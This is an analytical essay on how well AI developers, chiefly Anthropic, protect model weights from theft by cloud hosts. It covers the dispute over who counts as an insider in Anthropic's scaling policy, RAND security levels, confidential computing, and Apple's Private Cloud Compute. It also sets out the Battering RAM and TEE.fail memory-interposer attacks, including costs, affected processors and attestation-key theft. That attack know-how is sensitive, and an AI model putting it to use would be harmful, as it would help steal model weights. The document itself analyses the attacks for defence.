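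Anthropic had just announced that Microsoft would host Claude too, and Habryka added a more serious charge, with much less confidence, that Microsoft's data centres were substantially less secure than Amazon's or Google's. If so, ordinary criminals might be able to steal the weights without help from any executive. The post's only evidence is Microsoft's reputation. The theft of Microsoft's signing key in 2023 somewhat supports the worry, but it was a failure of Microsoft's identity systems and is weak evidence about the physical security of its data centres.

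Habryka did not think Anthropic had been especially reckless. The complaint was that Anthropic had promised one thing and done another.

### Who counts as an insider

Much of the argument depends on a footnote that Anthropic changed on 14 May 2025. In version 2.1, Anthropic promised to deal with most of the risk from insiders, excluding only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In version 2.2, it excluded every insider working for a state and every "sophisticated insider", defined as anyone who had, or could ask for, access to "systems that process model weights". Anthropic still promised to stop "basic" insiders, who had no such access.

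Anthropic (2026) calls this a "minor revision" in its list of past versions and explains it in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The weapons scenarios it considered involved many people using an unprotected model, which it thought was more likely to result from a trick that defeats the filters than from theft. It also thought that few employees could steal the weights, so leaving those employees out made little difference.

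Eight days after the change, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. Some observers complained that the company had weakened the standard just in time to meet it. The timing does look bad, but that doesn't make the reasons for the change wrong. A better objection is that outside hackers often get in by taking over an employee's account. Anthropic had promised to keep out criminal gangs but not sophisticated insiders, and a gang that hijacked the account of an engineer with access to the right machines would have everything such an insider has.

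The footnote did not mention employees of other companies, so it is unclear whether a host's employees count as insiders. If they do, Anthropic had excluded Habryka's executive from its promise. Otherwise, the executive's team is a corporate espionage team, which Anthropic had promised to stop.

The policy's wording supports Habryka's reading. Anthropic attached the footnote to the words "internal employees". It also required itself to document how its models would meet the standard "even if they are deployed in a third-party partner's environment". That clause isn't conclusive, because Anthropic could have meant it to cover only hackers who attack a host, not the host's own people. But someone who read the policy without Anthropic's explanation would probably not guess that "insider" included a vice-president at Google.

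Holden Karnofsky, who works on the policy at Anthropic, did not find the company's reading strange and pointed to CISA's definition of insider threats. Security specialists commonly count contractors and suppliers as insiders, because anyone with legitimate access is hard to defend against, whoever employs them. Karnofsky added that a host has its own reasons to keep this group small and well vetted.

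Habryka had asked between five and fifteen people, and none of them read the word that way. This is weak evidence, since Habryka chose whom to ask. The disagreement over numbers is more useful. Habryka had pictured 50 to 100 sophisticated insiders, and estimated that Karnofsky's definition would include 2,000 to 3,000. Karnofsky doubted this, and thought the definition would cover more people inside Anthropic than outside it. Neither gave a count, though Anthropic and its hosts could presumably produce one.

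### Anthropic's replies

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied first. He wrote that Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections wherever it deployed its models, including in the cloud, and had made no exceptions. He could not discuss particular partners. Habryka asked whether this meant that no host could extract the weights, even on an executive's orders. According to Habryka, Clinton answered briefly by email that the 14 May change dealt with the concern, and added some remarks off the record.

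Karnofsky also cited the May change when he wrote that the threat Habryka described was "out of scope". He later explained that he had been thinking of sophisticated insiders as people with authorised access to the weights. Habryka objected that the footnote covered people with access to the machines, a much larger group. Karnofsky said he wasn't sure why Anthropic had worded it that way. He considered a host's employees to be within the standard if they could physically reach the machines but had no authorised access to the weights, and his impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them. He added that this was not his decision and that he did not know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners.

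| Reply | Is a host's executive covered by the promise? |
|---|---|
| Clinton, in public: ASL-3 applies in every cloud, without exceptions | Not stated |
| Clinton, by email, as Habryka reports it: the May change deals with the concern | Apparently not |
| Karnofsky, at first: the threat is out of scope | No |
| Karnofsky, later: host staff without authorised access to the weights are in scope | Yes, unless the executive has authorised access |

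Clinton's public statement is compatible with the rest, because Anthropic can apply the same standard everywhere even if that standard doesn't cover a certain kind of thief. But readers who saw only that statement might have concluded that Anthropic had a defense against the executive Habryka described, when Anthropic's position was that it had never promised one.

Karnofsky's two positions are harder to reconcile. A Microsoft executive presumably isn't authorised to look at Claude's weights, so under Karnofsky's later reading, Anthropic had promised to stop that executive after all. Karnofsky could resolve this by saying that hosts' senior executives do have authorised access, but Habryka found that idea very odd because these executives run Anthropic's competitors.

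The later position is also a claim about Anthropic's actual security rather than the wording of its policy. Anyone can read the policy to check whether an attacker is in scope, but Anthropic has published almost nothing that would let an outsider check whether it is protected from engineers at its hosts. Karnofsky may well be right that the weights would be hard to take for someone who can only log in to the same machine or stand next to it, but Habryka's executive could do much more than that.

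### Would a host try it?

Habryka thought there was about a 50% chance that at least one of Amazon, Google and Microsoft had a team capable of such a theft, but only about a 6% chance that one of them would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. Habryka expected a scandal on the scale of Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests if an attempt ever became public.

Some people thought even 6% was far too high. The entrepreneur Max Hodak objected that getting caught would hurt Microsoft more than anything it could gain. Habryka answered with a hypothetical in which 30% of Microsoft's share price depended on having the best model, stealing Anthropic's weights made Microsoft 10 percentage points more likely to have it, and the chance of getting caught was below 10%. The theft would then be worth about 3% of the company's value. With a 10% chance of getting caught, it would be profitable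 as long as getting caught cost Microsoft less than 30% of its value.

These numbers show that the idea isn't absurd, but they leave out several deterrents. Hodak pointed out that the theft would probably be a felony, so executives would risk prison while shareholders got most of the gain. The host could also lose a very large customer. And a team that stole the weights would have to use them without anyone in a large company asking where they came from.

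Karnofsky's best argument was about the harm a theft could cause rather than its probability. He worried mainly about terrorists, acting alone or in small groups, who might use a stolen model to make a weapon, which Google's executives are unlikely to do. A company can reasonably spend its security budget on other attackers first, and Habryka agreed that this was a fine decision for Anthropic, as long as it said so.

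The weakness Habryka described matters even if the host company has no intention of stealing model weights. An engineer there who spies for a foreign government could use some of the same access without any executive's approval. The low estimate covers deliberate theft by Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and doesn't account for how likely a spy is to get a job at one of them.

### What Anthropic asks of its hosts

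Anthropic published its fullest account of these protections, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), with the release of Claude Opus 4. The report lists attacks on cloud providers as one way a thief could reach Anthropic through its suppliers. Anthropic requires outside partners to have controls equivalent to its own, including strong login checks, approval before anyone gets access, code review by a second person, records of who did what, protection against insiders, and penetration testing.

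This list is sensible and shows that Anthropic had considered its hosts, but the description is only one sentence long. Anthropic does not explain who carries out the penetration tests, whether the tests cover the hypervisor or the control plane, or whether it sees the results. A provider could satisfy the wording with the kind of yearly test it already commissions for other customers.

The rest of the account is about Anthropic's own people and systems. Employees who need access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold the weights, which gives defenders time to notice and block a transfer. At a tenth of a gigabit per second, for instance, copying two terabytes would take almost two days.

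Both measures would slow an intruder inside Anthropic's tenancy but would do little against the cloud provider. Someone who reads the weights from a server's memory doesn't need Anthropic's approval, and can carry them out of the building on a disk without using the limited connection. If the limit runs on the provider's network equipment, the provider may be able to lift it.

Anthropic's list of physical attacks includes break-ins at offices and pressure on employees, but not break-ins at data centres. The physical controls Anthropic describes are mostly for its offices.

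Outside auditors also reviewed an early design of the ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements. Anthropic hires penetration testers and red teams to attack its infrastructure and products to find ways to reach the weights. In the policy, Anthropic had said that it expected this testing to be regular, independent and broad in scope. The account does not indicate that the testers ever attacked the layers run by a host, and the hosts' published rules would have required special permission for that. Even the broadest testing Anthropic could arrange may therefore have covered only its own tenancy.

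Anthropic wrote that the first version of its protections would "almost certainly not be perfect" and that it was not claiming total assurance.

### What the 2026 versions kept and dropped

Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) said it had learned a great deal about the policy's benefits and shortcomings in more than two years. Version 3.0 omits most of the wording that Habryka had relied on.

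| Subject | Version 2.2 | Versions 3.0 to 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves Anthropic promises to stop | A list of groups, with named exclusions | No such list |
| Copies of the weights at a host | Anthropic must document how they meet the standard | No such clause |
| ASL-3 protections | Required for certain models | Anthropic will maintain or improve them, but the details may change |
| If protections fall short | Anthropic restricts deployment and further development | No general duty to stop; some commitments that depend on what competitors do |
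| Contracts with deployment partners | A designated officer reviews the major ones | The same |

Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite, which was unrelated to hosts, was that one careful developer can't make AI safe by itself (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.0, 2026). If it stopped to improve its protections while others carried on, it argues, the least careful companies would set the pace. So it now separates what it plans to do whatever happens from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it doesn't promise to follow the recommendations if other companies don't. It also says it found detailed lists of controls for future models too rigid.

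Later versions did not restore the old wording. Version 3.1 clarified when Anthropic would consider AI research to be automated. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, more power over outside reviews. Version 3.3 changed the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons, and version 3.4, of 8 July 2026, mostly changed how Anthropic reports on risks.

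Karnofsky had told Habryka that he would push for the next version to clarify or revise the disputed wording. He had also said that he was coming to see so much specific detail as a mistake. Anthropic revised the wording by removing the detail. Habryka's accusation no longer fits the policy because Anthropic has stopped making the promise, but this change does not make the weights any harder to steal.

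One of the new recommendations would answer Habryka's question in Anthropic's favour. For the most capable models, Anthropic recommends security strong enough to protect against the most dangerous attackers outside a credible industry-wide safety regime. Companies inside the regime "would not need to be treated as threats to each other's model weights". If Google and Microsoft joined, the recommendation would not require other members to protect their weights from Google's and Microsoft's executives.

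Under the same recommendation, developers should make sure that insiders with the highest levels of access, including the chief executive, can't use a model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic mentions employees and contractors here. A cloud provider is a contractor in the ordinary sense, but it is again unclear whether Anthropic means to include the provider's staff.

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months in place of its old promises. The report must describe the protections Anthropic has in place, and Anthropic must then keep to that description or report significant changes. For the most capable models, an outside reviewer must examine the report if Anthropic has cut a lot from the public version. The reviewer sees nearly all of the report and publishes an opinion on it.

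This review could become a better check than the old policy, under which Anthropic's own executives decided whether it had met the standard, but that depends on who does the reviewing. Anthropic looks for people with experience of testing models for dangerous abilities, who may know little about hypervisors or data centres. Since version 3.4, the policy has let Anthropic split a report among reviewers by expertise, so a cloud security specialist could review the part about hosts. The public may learn little from that part, because Anthropic can leave out anything its contracts with other companies require it to keep confidential. Anthropic also hires someone about once a year to check whether it followed its own procedures, but not whether the protections work.

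### RAND's levels and what they would demand of a host

Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for its most demanding thresholds. RAND is an American research organisation, and its report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues, sorts protection into five security levels. Each level should stop a certain class of attacker, and Nevo and colleagues describe roughly what such an attacker could spend on one operation.

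| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical effort |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading states, in their ordinary operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
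| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Weights that could change the balance of power between countries might well become a top priority for a state, and SL4 security would then not be enough. Nevo and colleagues thought in 2024 that a company could not reach SL5 without help from governments.

The levels also help gauge the tests that hosts already undergo. A European bank's test under DORA needs at least three testers for at least 12 weeks. Seven VUSec researchers spent months on their attack on AWS and Google Cloud, which is close to the effort at SL3. No public test of a commercial cloud has come close to 100 people working for a year. Comparing effort alone somewhat understates the tests, because testers often start with accounts, permission and other help that a spy would have to work for. Still, passing these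 tests does not show that a host could withstand an ordinary operation by a leading state.

Some of RAND's recommendations would be difficult for a company that rents its machines to follow. Nevo and colleagues advise developers to keep all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems. Anthropic instead serves Claude from many regions of three cloud providers, because its customers want it there. It could limit its most dangerous models to a few specially guarded sites, but then it would have less capacity, and distant customers would get slower service.

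RAND also advises developers to reduce the number of people with access, run programmes against insider threats and hire advanced outside red teams. A developer can do all of this within its own company, but if a cloud provider hosts its models, the provider would have to vet the engineers who maintain those racks, require two people for any work on them, and let a red team try to bribe, deceive or sneak past the engineers. The provider would also have to protect its firmware-signing process and identity service to the same standard, because a state that controlled either could bypass the physical security. RAND also recommends confidential computing, which only works if the host installs suitable hardware.

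A host can't easily do this for one customer and leave everything else unchanged. The closest existing example is the Pentagon's secret clouds, which providers built separately from their commercial ones.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's scale. The September 2025 version recommends SL2 for models that reach several thresholds for weapons and hacking, and up to SL4 for a model that could automate AI research. Unlike Anthropic, Google DeepMind doesn't need terms for an outside host, because Google owns the data centres. The engineers who maintain the servers work for the same parent company as the researchers, so they are insiders by any definition.

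OpenAI's position is much more like Anthropic's, since it also rents from other companies. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework calls for several layers of defence, tight access control and regular outside audits, but does not set out separate terms for the companies that host OpenAI's models. A year earlier, in *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*, OpenAI had asked the industry for accelerators that can prove what they are running, stronger separation between tenants, and better physical security in data centres. Those were proposals for research and investment, and OpenAI did not say which of its hosts met them.

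Anthropic was the most exposed to criticism like Habryka's partly because it had put more of its security commitments in writing. A developer with a vaguer policy can have the same problem with its hosts without breaking a promise.

### What an outside verifier could check today

An independent verifier could assess how safe the weights are from a host's own staff if Anthropic and that host agreed to it. Most of the relevant records should already exist, and the verifier could examine them without attacking any systems.

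| Question | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Where do the weights run? | Anthropic's deployment records and the host's list of servers | The host could lie about where a server is |
| Who can reach those servers? | The host's lists of people with physical or remote access | Some managers may be able to add names |
| Has anyone opened one? | Door logs, camera footage and maintenance records | The host keeps all of them |
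| What must the host do? | Its contract with Anthropic | A contract shows what the host owes, not what it does |
| Has anyone attacked the layers below the tenancy? | Reports from the host's red team and its outside testers | The host chose the targets |

The list of names would be a good place to start, because it would show whether there are dozens or thousands of sophisticated insiders and how many of them work for the host. The verifier could then interview a sample of these people and find out which countries they work from.

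A host that wanted to deceive the verifier could alter its own records, but it would have to alter several consistently. Someone attaching a probe to a server will often have to switch the server off first, and Anthropic would see that outage from its own tenancy. The verifier could check every unexplained outage over six months for a matching maintenance order, an entry in the door log and camera footage of the person who did the work. One missing record might be a clerical error, but a pattern of them would be worth investigating. The verifier could also visit a data centre unannounced and put numbered seals on the servers.

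Anthropic's October 2024 plans for ASL-3 included using decoys, including fake model weights, to catch intruders. It could do something similar on its rented servers by leaving a working credential in memory that none of its own software uses. If anyone tried to log in with it, Anthropic would know that someone had read the memory. Every provider's rules allow this, since the decoy never leaves the tenancy. However, a careful thief who wanted only the weights would not use the credential, so a lack of login attempts would be little evidence that the memory had not been read.

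None of this evidence would be enough against an executive determined to cheat, because the verifier would still depend on cameras, logs and lists that the executive's company controls. A statement signed by the hardware about what it is running would be harder to fake, as long as the hardware can resist tampering by its owners.

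## Hardware that is meant to keep the provider out

Confidential computing, the encryption of memory in use, is the main proposal for protecting weights from the company that hosts them. The hardware also signs a statement of what software is running, which the developer can check remotely. If this worked perfectly, it would matter much less that a developer can't test its host's hypervisor or engineers. In 2025, however, two groups of researchers broke the protection on Intel and AMD servers with equipment that cost less than $1,000. They needed physical access to the server, which a host always has.

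### From start-up to decrypted weights

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, describes a design for serving a model on hardware meant to keep the cloud provider out. Nobody can yet run a large model on encrypted weights at a useful speed, so the design decrypts the weights only inside an enclave, an area of memory that even the server's operating system and hypervisor can't access.

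Loading a model takes five steps:

1. The developer encrypts the weights, uploads them to ordinary cloud storage and keeps the key elsewhere.
2. The host starts a program in an enclave. The hardware computes a fingerprint of that program and of the software that started it. Even a tiny change to the program would change the fingerprint.
3. The program creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware signs a statement containing the fingerprint and the public key. This is the attestation.
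4. The developer's key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one it expects. If both are right, it locks the weights' key with the temporary public key and sends it. The host relays the message but can't read it, because the private key never leaves the enclave.
5. The program decrypts the weights inside the enclave and sends them to the accelerator over an encrypted connection. The accelerator decrypts them in its own memory, with its debugging features switched off.

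If an engineer at the host changes the program to also save the weights to a disk, the fingerprint no longer matches and the key service does not send the key. The engineer could instead copy the two-terabyte file from storage, but it is useless without the key.

The fingerprint shows only that the approved program is running, so somebody has to check that the program doesn't leak the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that the developer and the host both read the source code, build the program separately and compare the results. The program contains no secrets, so the developer could let outsiders inspect it too.

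### Whom the design distrusts

The design assumes that the attacker controls everything outside the enclave, including the rest of the server, the network and the storage. The developer, the host and the users each treat the other two as possible thieves. These assumptions cover Habryka's example of a disloyal executive at a host, whether or not Anthropic's policy covered it.

Everyone still has to trust the chip makers. On many servers these are Intel or AMD for the processor and NVIDIA for the accelerator, all separate companies from the cloud provider. With Nitro Enclaves, AWS is both the cloud provider and the company that vouches for the hardware. An AWS attestation could expose tampering by a rogue engineer or an intruder, but it is weak evidence that AWS itself has not tampered with the system.

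A developer also has to decide where to put the key service. The host's own service is the most convenient, but the host has physical access to it and could get around its rules. An intruder who took over the developer's administrator account could edit the rule about who may decrypt the weights. The flaw that Mollema found in Entra ID might have allowed this in Azure.

The developer can avoid both problems by running its own key service outside the host's cloud. But building a service that reliably recognises genuine attestations is difficult, and the developer must also defend it against attacks from the internet. For SL4 and SL5, the two highest security levels on RAND's scale, the protected hardware must generate the key and keep it. In practice, this means running the key service in an enclave, but some enclaves have no permanent storage and would lose the key when the machine shut down.

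For the riskiest models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to load the weights. This would suit a model that runs on a few servers better than one that runs in dozens of regions, where some server is probably always starting up.

### What it leaves exposed

The design covers only serving. A thief could still target backups or the training cluster, which may hold readable checkpoints. The paper raises the possibility of training the most dangerous models inside protected hardware so that even the developer never has a readable copy, but it doesn't explain how to build such a system.

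It also leaves out the connections between accelerators. This is a serious gap for frontier models, which run across many chips. A server may have to send the weights over those connections while loading the model, even if the weights stay in place afterward.

An enclave can't protect against mistakes in the program inside it. The program has to read data that arrives through the host, and a bug in that code could let the host into the enclave. After fixing such a bug, the developer must set its key service to reject the old version. Otherwise the host could start the old version, which would still pass the fingerprint check, and exploit the bug.

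The encrypted file is also worth stealing, because a state could copy it now and wait until someone leaks the key or finds a way to break the encryption.

### What the hardware supports in 2026

NVIDIA's H100 accelerator and its newer Blackwell chips have the necessary protection built in. Pattern Labs and Anthropic use the H100 as their example. InfoQ (2026) reports that Google Cloud has begun offering, in preview, protected virtual machines with a cheaper Blackwell chip. DigiCert, a company that issues digital certificates, verifies the virtual machines' attestations independently of Google.

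It is less clear whether accelerators that the clouds design themselves can keep the provider out. Google makes its own, called TPUs, and uses them for Private AI Compute, a service that runs AI features on users' private data. Google says it encrypts the service's memory with AMD's technology and serves language models on a "hardened TPU platform". This suggests that the TPU relies more on Google's controls around the chip than on an enclave inside it. Those controls may be enough for users who trust Google, but they wouldn't satisfy a developer who wanted protection from Google.

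By June 2025, AWS, Google and Microsoft all offered some form of confidential computing. But protecting the processor doesn't help much if the accelerator isn't protected too. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a way to attach an ordinary accelerator to an enclave, but warn that it isn't fully secure because the weights travel to the accelerator unencrypted.

Most available products protect users' prompts rather than weights. The AI developer Cohere sells Model Vault Encrypted, which Cohere's *Security Model* says keeps prompts and responses from whoever operates the machines. *OpenPcc* (2026), a research design for serving language models on widely available protected hardware, is also mainly about privacy. The same hardware could protect weights, but the developer has to set up the encryption and key release for them separately. Otherwise, a host that can't read prompts may still be able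 to read the weights.

### Battering RAM and TEE.fail

The two attacks from 2025 both use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. They exploit the same weakness in how Intel and AMD encrypt server memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same result, as long as the key doesn't change. Someone watching the traffic can therefore tell when a value repeats and sometimes work out what it is. Old encrypted data also remains valid if an attacker puts it back later.

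Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham published Battering RAM in September 2025. Their interposer behaves normally while the server starts up, so it passes the server's checks. It then redirects the processor's requests to memory that the attacker controls, according to The Hacker News (2025). The year before, the same team had broken AMD's protection with BadRAM, an attack that used $10 of equipment. The chip makers' fixes for BadRAM did not stop the Battering RAM interposer.

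*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) followed a month later and describes an interposer that reads signals without altering them. Earlier work had estimated that such equipment cost about $170,000. The team built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

| | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of equipment | Under €50 | Under $1,000 |
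| Type of memory | DDR4, the older kind | DDR5, the newer kind |
| Intel processors affected | Third-generation Xeon | Fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon, Xeon 6 |
| AMD processors affected | DDR4 servers with AMD's protected virtual machines | Servers with the same feature, up to Zen 5 |
| Access needed | The server's main board, and high privileges on the server | A memory slot, and control of the operating system |
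| What the interposer does | Redirects requests to memory | Records encrypted traffic |

The most damaging result of TEE.fail was the theft of a secret attestation key from a machine that Intel's own system rated as fully up to date. Intel's signature on an attestation ultimately depends on such a key in each processor. With the stolen key, the researchers could sign false statements that a computer was running approved software in an enclave when it had no protection.

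NVIDIA's protection failed along with Intel's. The researchers presented an attestation from an NVIDIA accelerator in another computer as their own, and the checking software accepted it. They didn't need to break the accelerator because they could already forge the Intel attestation, which is supposed to verify the computer the accelerator belongs to.

Neither attack demonstrates copying a model's weights out of an accelerator. The interposers monitor ordinary memory modules, while the accelerator keeps the weights in its own memory. But a forged attestation could cause the developer's key service to release the key, which a thief could use to decrypt the stored weights.

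### Why the chip makers won't fix it

Intel says in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research doesn't change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it has no plans for a fix because it also considers such attacks out of scope. AMD had given the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) on the day Battering RAM came out.

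The makers have a reasonable case. They had published these limits before the attacks, and they expected customers to keep their servers in guarded buildings. They also gave up stronger encryption for a practical reason. Intel's older version for personal computers varied the encryption every time it wrote data, which would have defeated this kind of attack. But it could protect only 512 megabytes of memory, a tiny fraction of the size of a frontier model, while the server version protects up to a terabyte.

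A software update can't restore the older method, because the encryption is built into the processor. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that this is true of its current chips. *TEE Anchor* concludes that waiting for better hardware wasn't realistic in 2026.

The manufacturers also exclude some attacks that don't require anyone to touch the server. AMD's *SNPeek* describes certain leaks visible to a malicious hypervisor as known and out of scope, although AMD has added features to its newest processors to limit some of them. Other flaws do get fixed. In August 2026, after updating its servers, Google Cloud disclosed flaws in the firmware behind Intel's protected virtual machines that could have let a host with high privileges bypass attestation or decrypt memory. The company that could exploit such a flaw also installs the fix, so a developer that distrusts its host should have its key service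 require proof of the new firmware version before releasing a key.

### When the host owns the building

TEE.fail is a serious threat to blockchain networks that let anyone join with a computer at home, because the attacker may own the machine. The paper demonstrates the attack on several such networks. A large cloud's data centre is much better protected against strangers. But the purpose of using confidential computing for weights is to avoid trusting the host, and Intel and AMD rely on the host to keep attackers away from the hardware.

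KU Leuven names data-centre maintenance staff and large-scale government surveillance as two routes to the main board. It also says that Battering RAM leaves no trace. That is probably true of the server's own software, but someone still has to reach the machine and install the device. A verifier could look for evidence of this in door logs and unexplained outages.

Both attacks require control of the server's software as well as physical access. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) reports that TEE.fail takes about three minutes once the attacker has both. At a big provider, the technician who replaces memory modules probably can't change the operating system, and the engineer who can change it may work in another country. A lone spy would therefore have to recruit a second person or find a software flaw, but an executive could order both employees to cooperate.

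A thief could also try to steal an attestation key from a second-hand server, then use it to forge statements about a machine that was never in the host's data centre. A developer can block this by making its key service accept only a list of processors it knows are in a guarded building. Chuang and colleagues report that several projects have begun using such lists or checking where the hardware is. These measures work well against outsiders but not against the host, which owns the building and every processor on the list.

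RAND recommends an enclave with protection against physical attacks for SL4 and SL5. Current Intel and AMD servers don't provide that protection on their own, so the host would have to add locked cages, sensors that detect an opened case, cameras that the developer can monitor, or something similar.

Confidential computing is still worth having because it reduces the number of people who could steal the weights alone, though not to zero. An administrator with remote access, who might otherwise copy the weights from a server's memory, would need an unpatched flaw or an accomplice with physical access to the server.

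### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple uses related ideas to let outsiders test its servers. In 2024 it introduced Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. PCC runs on servers with Apple's own chips, in Apple's own data centres. Before sending a request, the phone checks that the server is running software listed in a public log.

According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, researchers can download the programs that run on the servers, read the source code of some important parts, and start a copy of the server software on a Mac. They can then change the copy, debug it and run demonstration models on it. Apple made only small changes to the copy, mostly to make the kernel and start-up process work in a virtual machine.

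Apple also pays for flaws:

| What the researcher demonstrates | Maximum award |
|---|---|
| Running any code on a server, with any permissions, through a remote attack | $1,000,000 |
| Getting at users' requests through a remote attack | $250,000 |
| Getting at users' data from a privileged position on the network | $150,000 |
| Running code that the attestation doesn't cover | $100,000 |
| Data leaking by accident because of a configuration mistake | $50,000 |

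Apple's top award is four times what Google's kvmCTF and Microsoft's Hyper-V programme offer for a full escape.

Drinor, a researcher at the security company Sentry, has already used this arrangement to find a serious flaw, described in Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026). The bug was in the program that prepares a PCC server when it starts. In Apple's research environment, Drinor could write files with full administrator rights and redirect the server's activity records to an outside machine. One safeguard that could have stopped this was an empty function in the source code Apple had published. Apple paid $150,000 for the discovery.

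Drinor's attack required control of the settings that a server loads as it starts, so an insider or an intruder in Apple's management systems could have used it more easily than an ordinary user. An outsider would find it hard to test for this kind of flaw on a normal cloud, because the attempt would break the provider's rules before it reached the flaw. Attestation would not have revealed the flaw either, because the flawed program was Apple's own approved version and its fingerprint would have been correct.

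The research environment can't show whether an attacker could gain control of those settings in one of Apple's data centres. Apple has commissioned an independent audit of its controls over the system that provisions PCC servers, and it publishes the results as a SOC 3 report. A SOC 3 report is a public summary of the kind of audit behind a SOC 2 report and has the same limits.

### Private Cloud Compute on Google's servers

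In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some requests would run in Google's data centres, on servers with NVIDIA accelerators, Intel processors and Google's Titan security chip. This made Apple much more like an AI developer that rents its machines. Apple kept control of the Private Cloud Compute software, and iPhones will send requests only to servers running versions that Apple has approved.

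Besides using confidential computing, Apple treats every layer of software on the server, from the firmware up, as something researchers should be able to inspect. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) say in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Google and Apple built open-source software for the host, the part of a server that runs beneath the customer's virtual machine. Anyone can look for flaws in that software on their own computer, without the permission that Google's customers need to test its live services.

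Apple also records the hardware in an append-only ledger, so nobody can remove entries unnoticed. Attestation of any part that could leak users' data if compromised must rely on chips from at least two independent vendors. A key stolen from one Intel processor, as in TEE.fail, should therefore not be enough to pass off another computer as a PCC server. The protection against Google itself is weaker if one of the two chips is Google's Titan, because Google also controls physical access to the other.

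Apple said it would introduce these protections gradually over the summer, and promised researchers access to live PCC servers in a special research mode. Researchers could then examine the real hardware, not just the copy on a Mac, but they wouldn't necessarily see how Google guards that hardware.

PCC protects users' requests, whereas an AI developer mainly wants to protect weights from theft. The example is still encouraging for developers because Apple got Google to publish part of a layer that ordinary customers may not attack, without legislation. Apple has unusual influence with Google, but Anthropic also has unusual influence there.

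A developer might reasonably want to keep its serving software private, since a competitor could learn from it how to run models more cheaply. It could publish only the part that receives the key and decrypts the weights, or show the rest to reviewers under a confidentiality agreement. Google did something similar for Private AI Compute. NCC Group (2025) reviewed selected components, including the source code of one server, and examined whether crash reports could expose private data. Readers learn more from the published findings than from a certificate, but they have to accept the choice of components.

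### What outsiders can test without permission

Researchers can test a layer without asking the provider when its software is published or its hardware is for sale. TEE.fail, BadRAM and Drinor's attack didn't put anyone's live service at risk.

| Layer | What outsiders can test on their own machines | What they can't test that way |
|---|---|---|
| Serving software | Published programs, as with PCC | Private programs, and flaws in how live servers are set up |
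| Hypervisor and host software | Open-source versions, including KVM and the PCC host software | Providers' private changes |
| Processors, memory and accelerators | Any type they can buy | Chips that a provider keeps for its own use |
| Control plane | Any parts the provider publishes | The working system, with its real keys and permissions |
| Supply chain | Samples of the same hardware | Whether someone altered a particular server before delivery |
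| Buildings | Nothing | Guards, locks, cameras and visitor procedures |
| Staff | Nothing | Whether engineers would take a bribe or fall for a trick |

This kind of testing also makes work for the provider, because somebody has to read the reports and AI has made it easy to produce bad ones. Ticong (2026) reported in *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood* that in August 2026 Apple limited how many open reports a researcher could have in its bounty programme after a flood of unchecked AI findings. A cap protects the reviewers' time, but it could also delay a genuine warning.

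Outsiders can inspect only part of the supply chain. A researcher can buy the same model of server and look for a hidden weakness in its design, but this won't show whether someone intercepted and altered a particular server on its way to the data centre. Apple's ledger makes it harder to add an unknown machine later, but a machine altered beforehand could enter the ledger looking normal. Detecting this requires opening some of the delivered servers and comparing their parts with trusted samples, which only the host or someone it lets in can do.

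Buildings and staff can't be published for inspection, so a red team has to test them by trying to get in, with the host's permission. Releasing floor plans and training manuals would help thieves more than testers, and it wouldn't show whether guards check badges at night. Apple offers up to a million dollars for a remote attack, but its list of awards doesn't include physical entry to the data centre.
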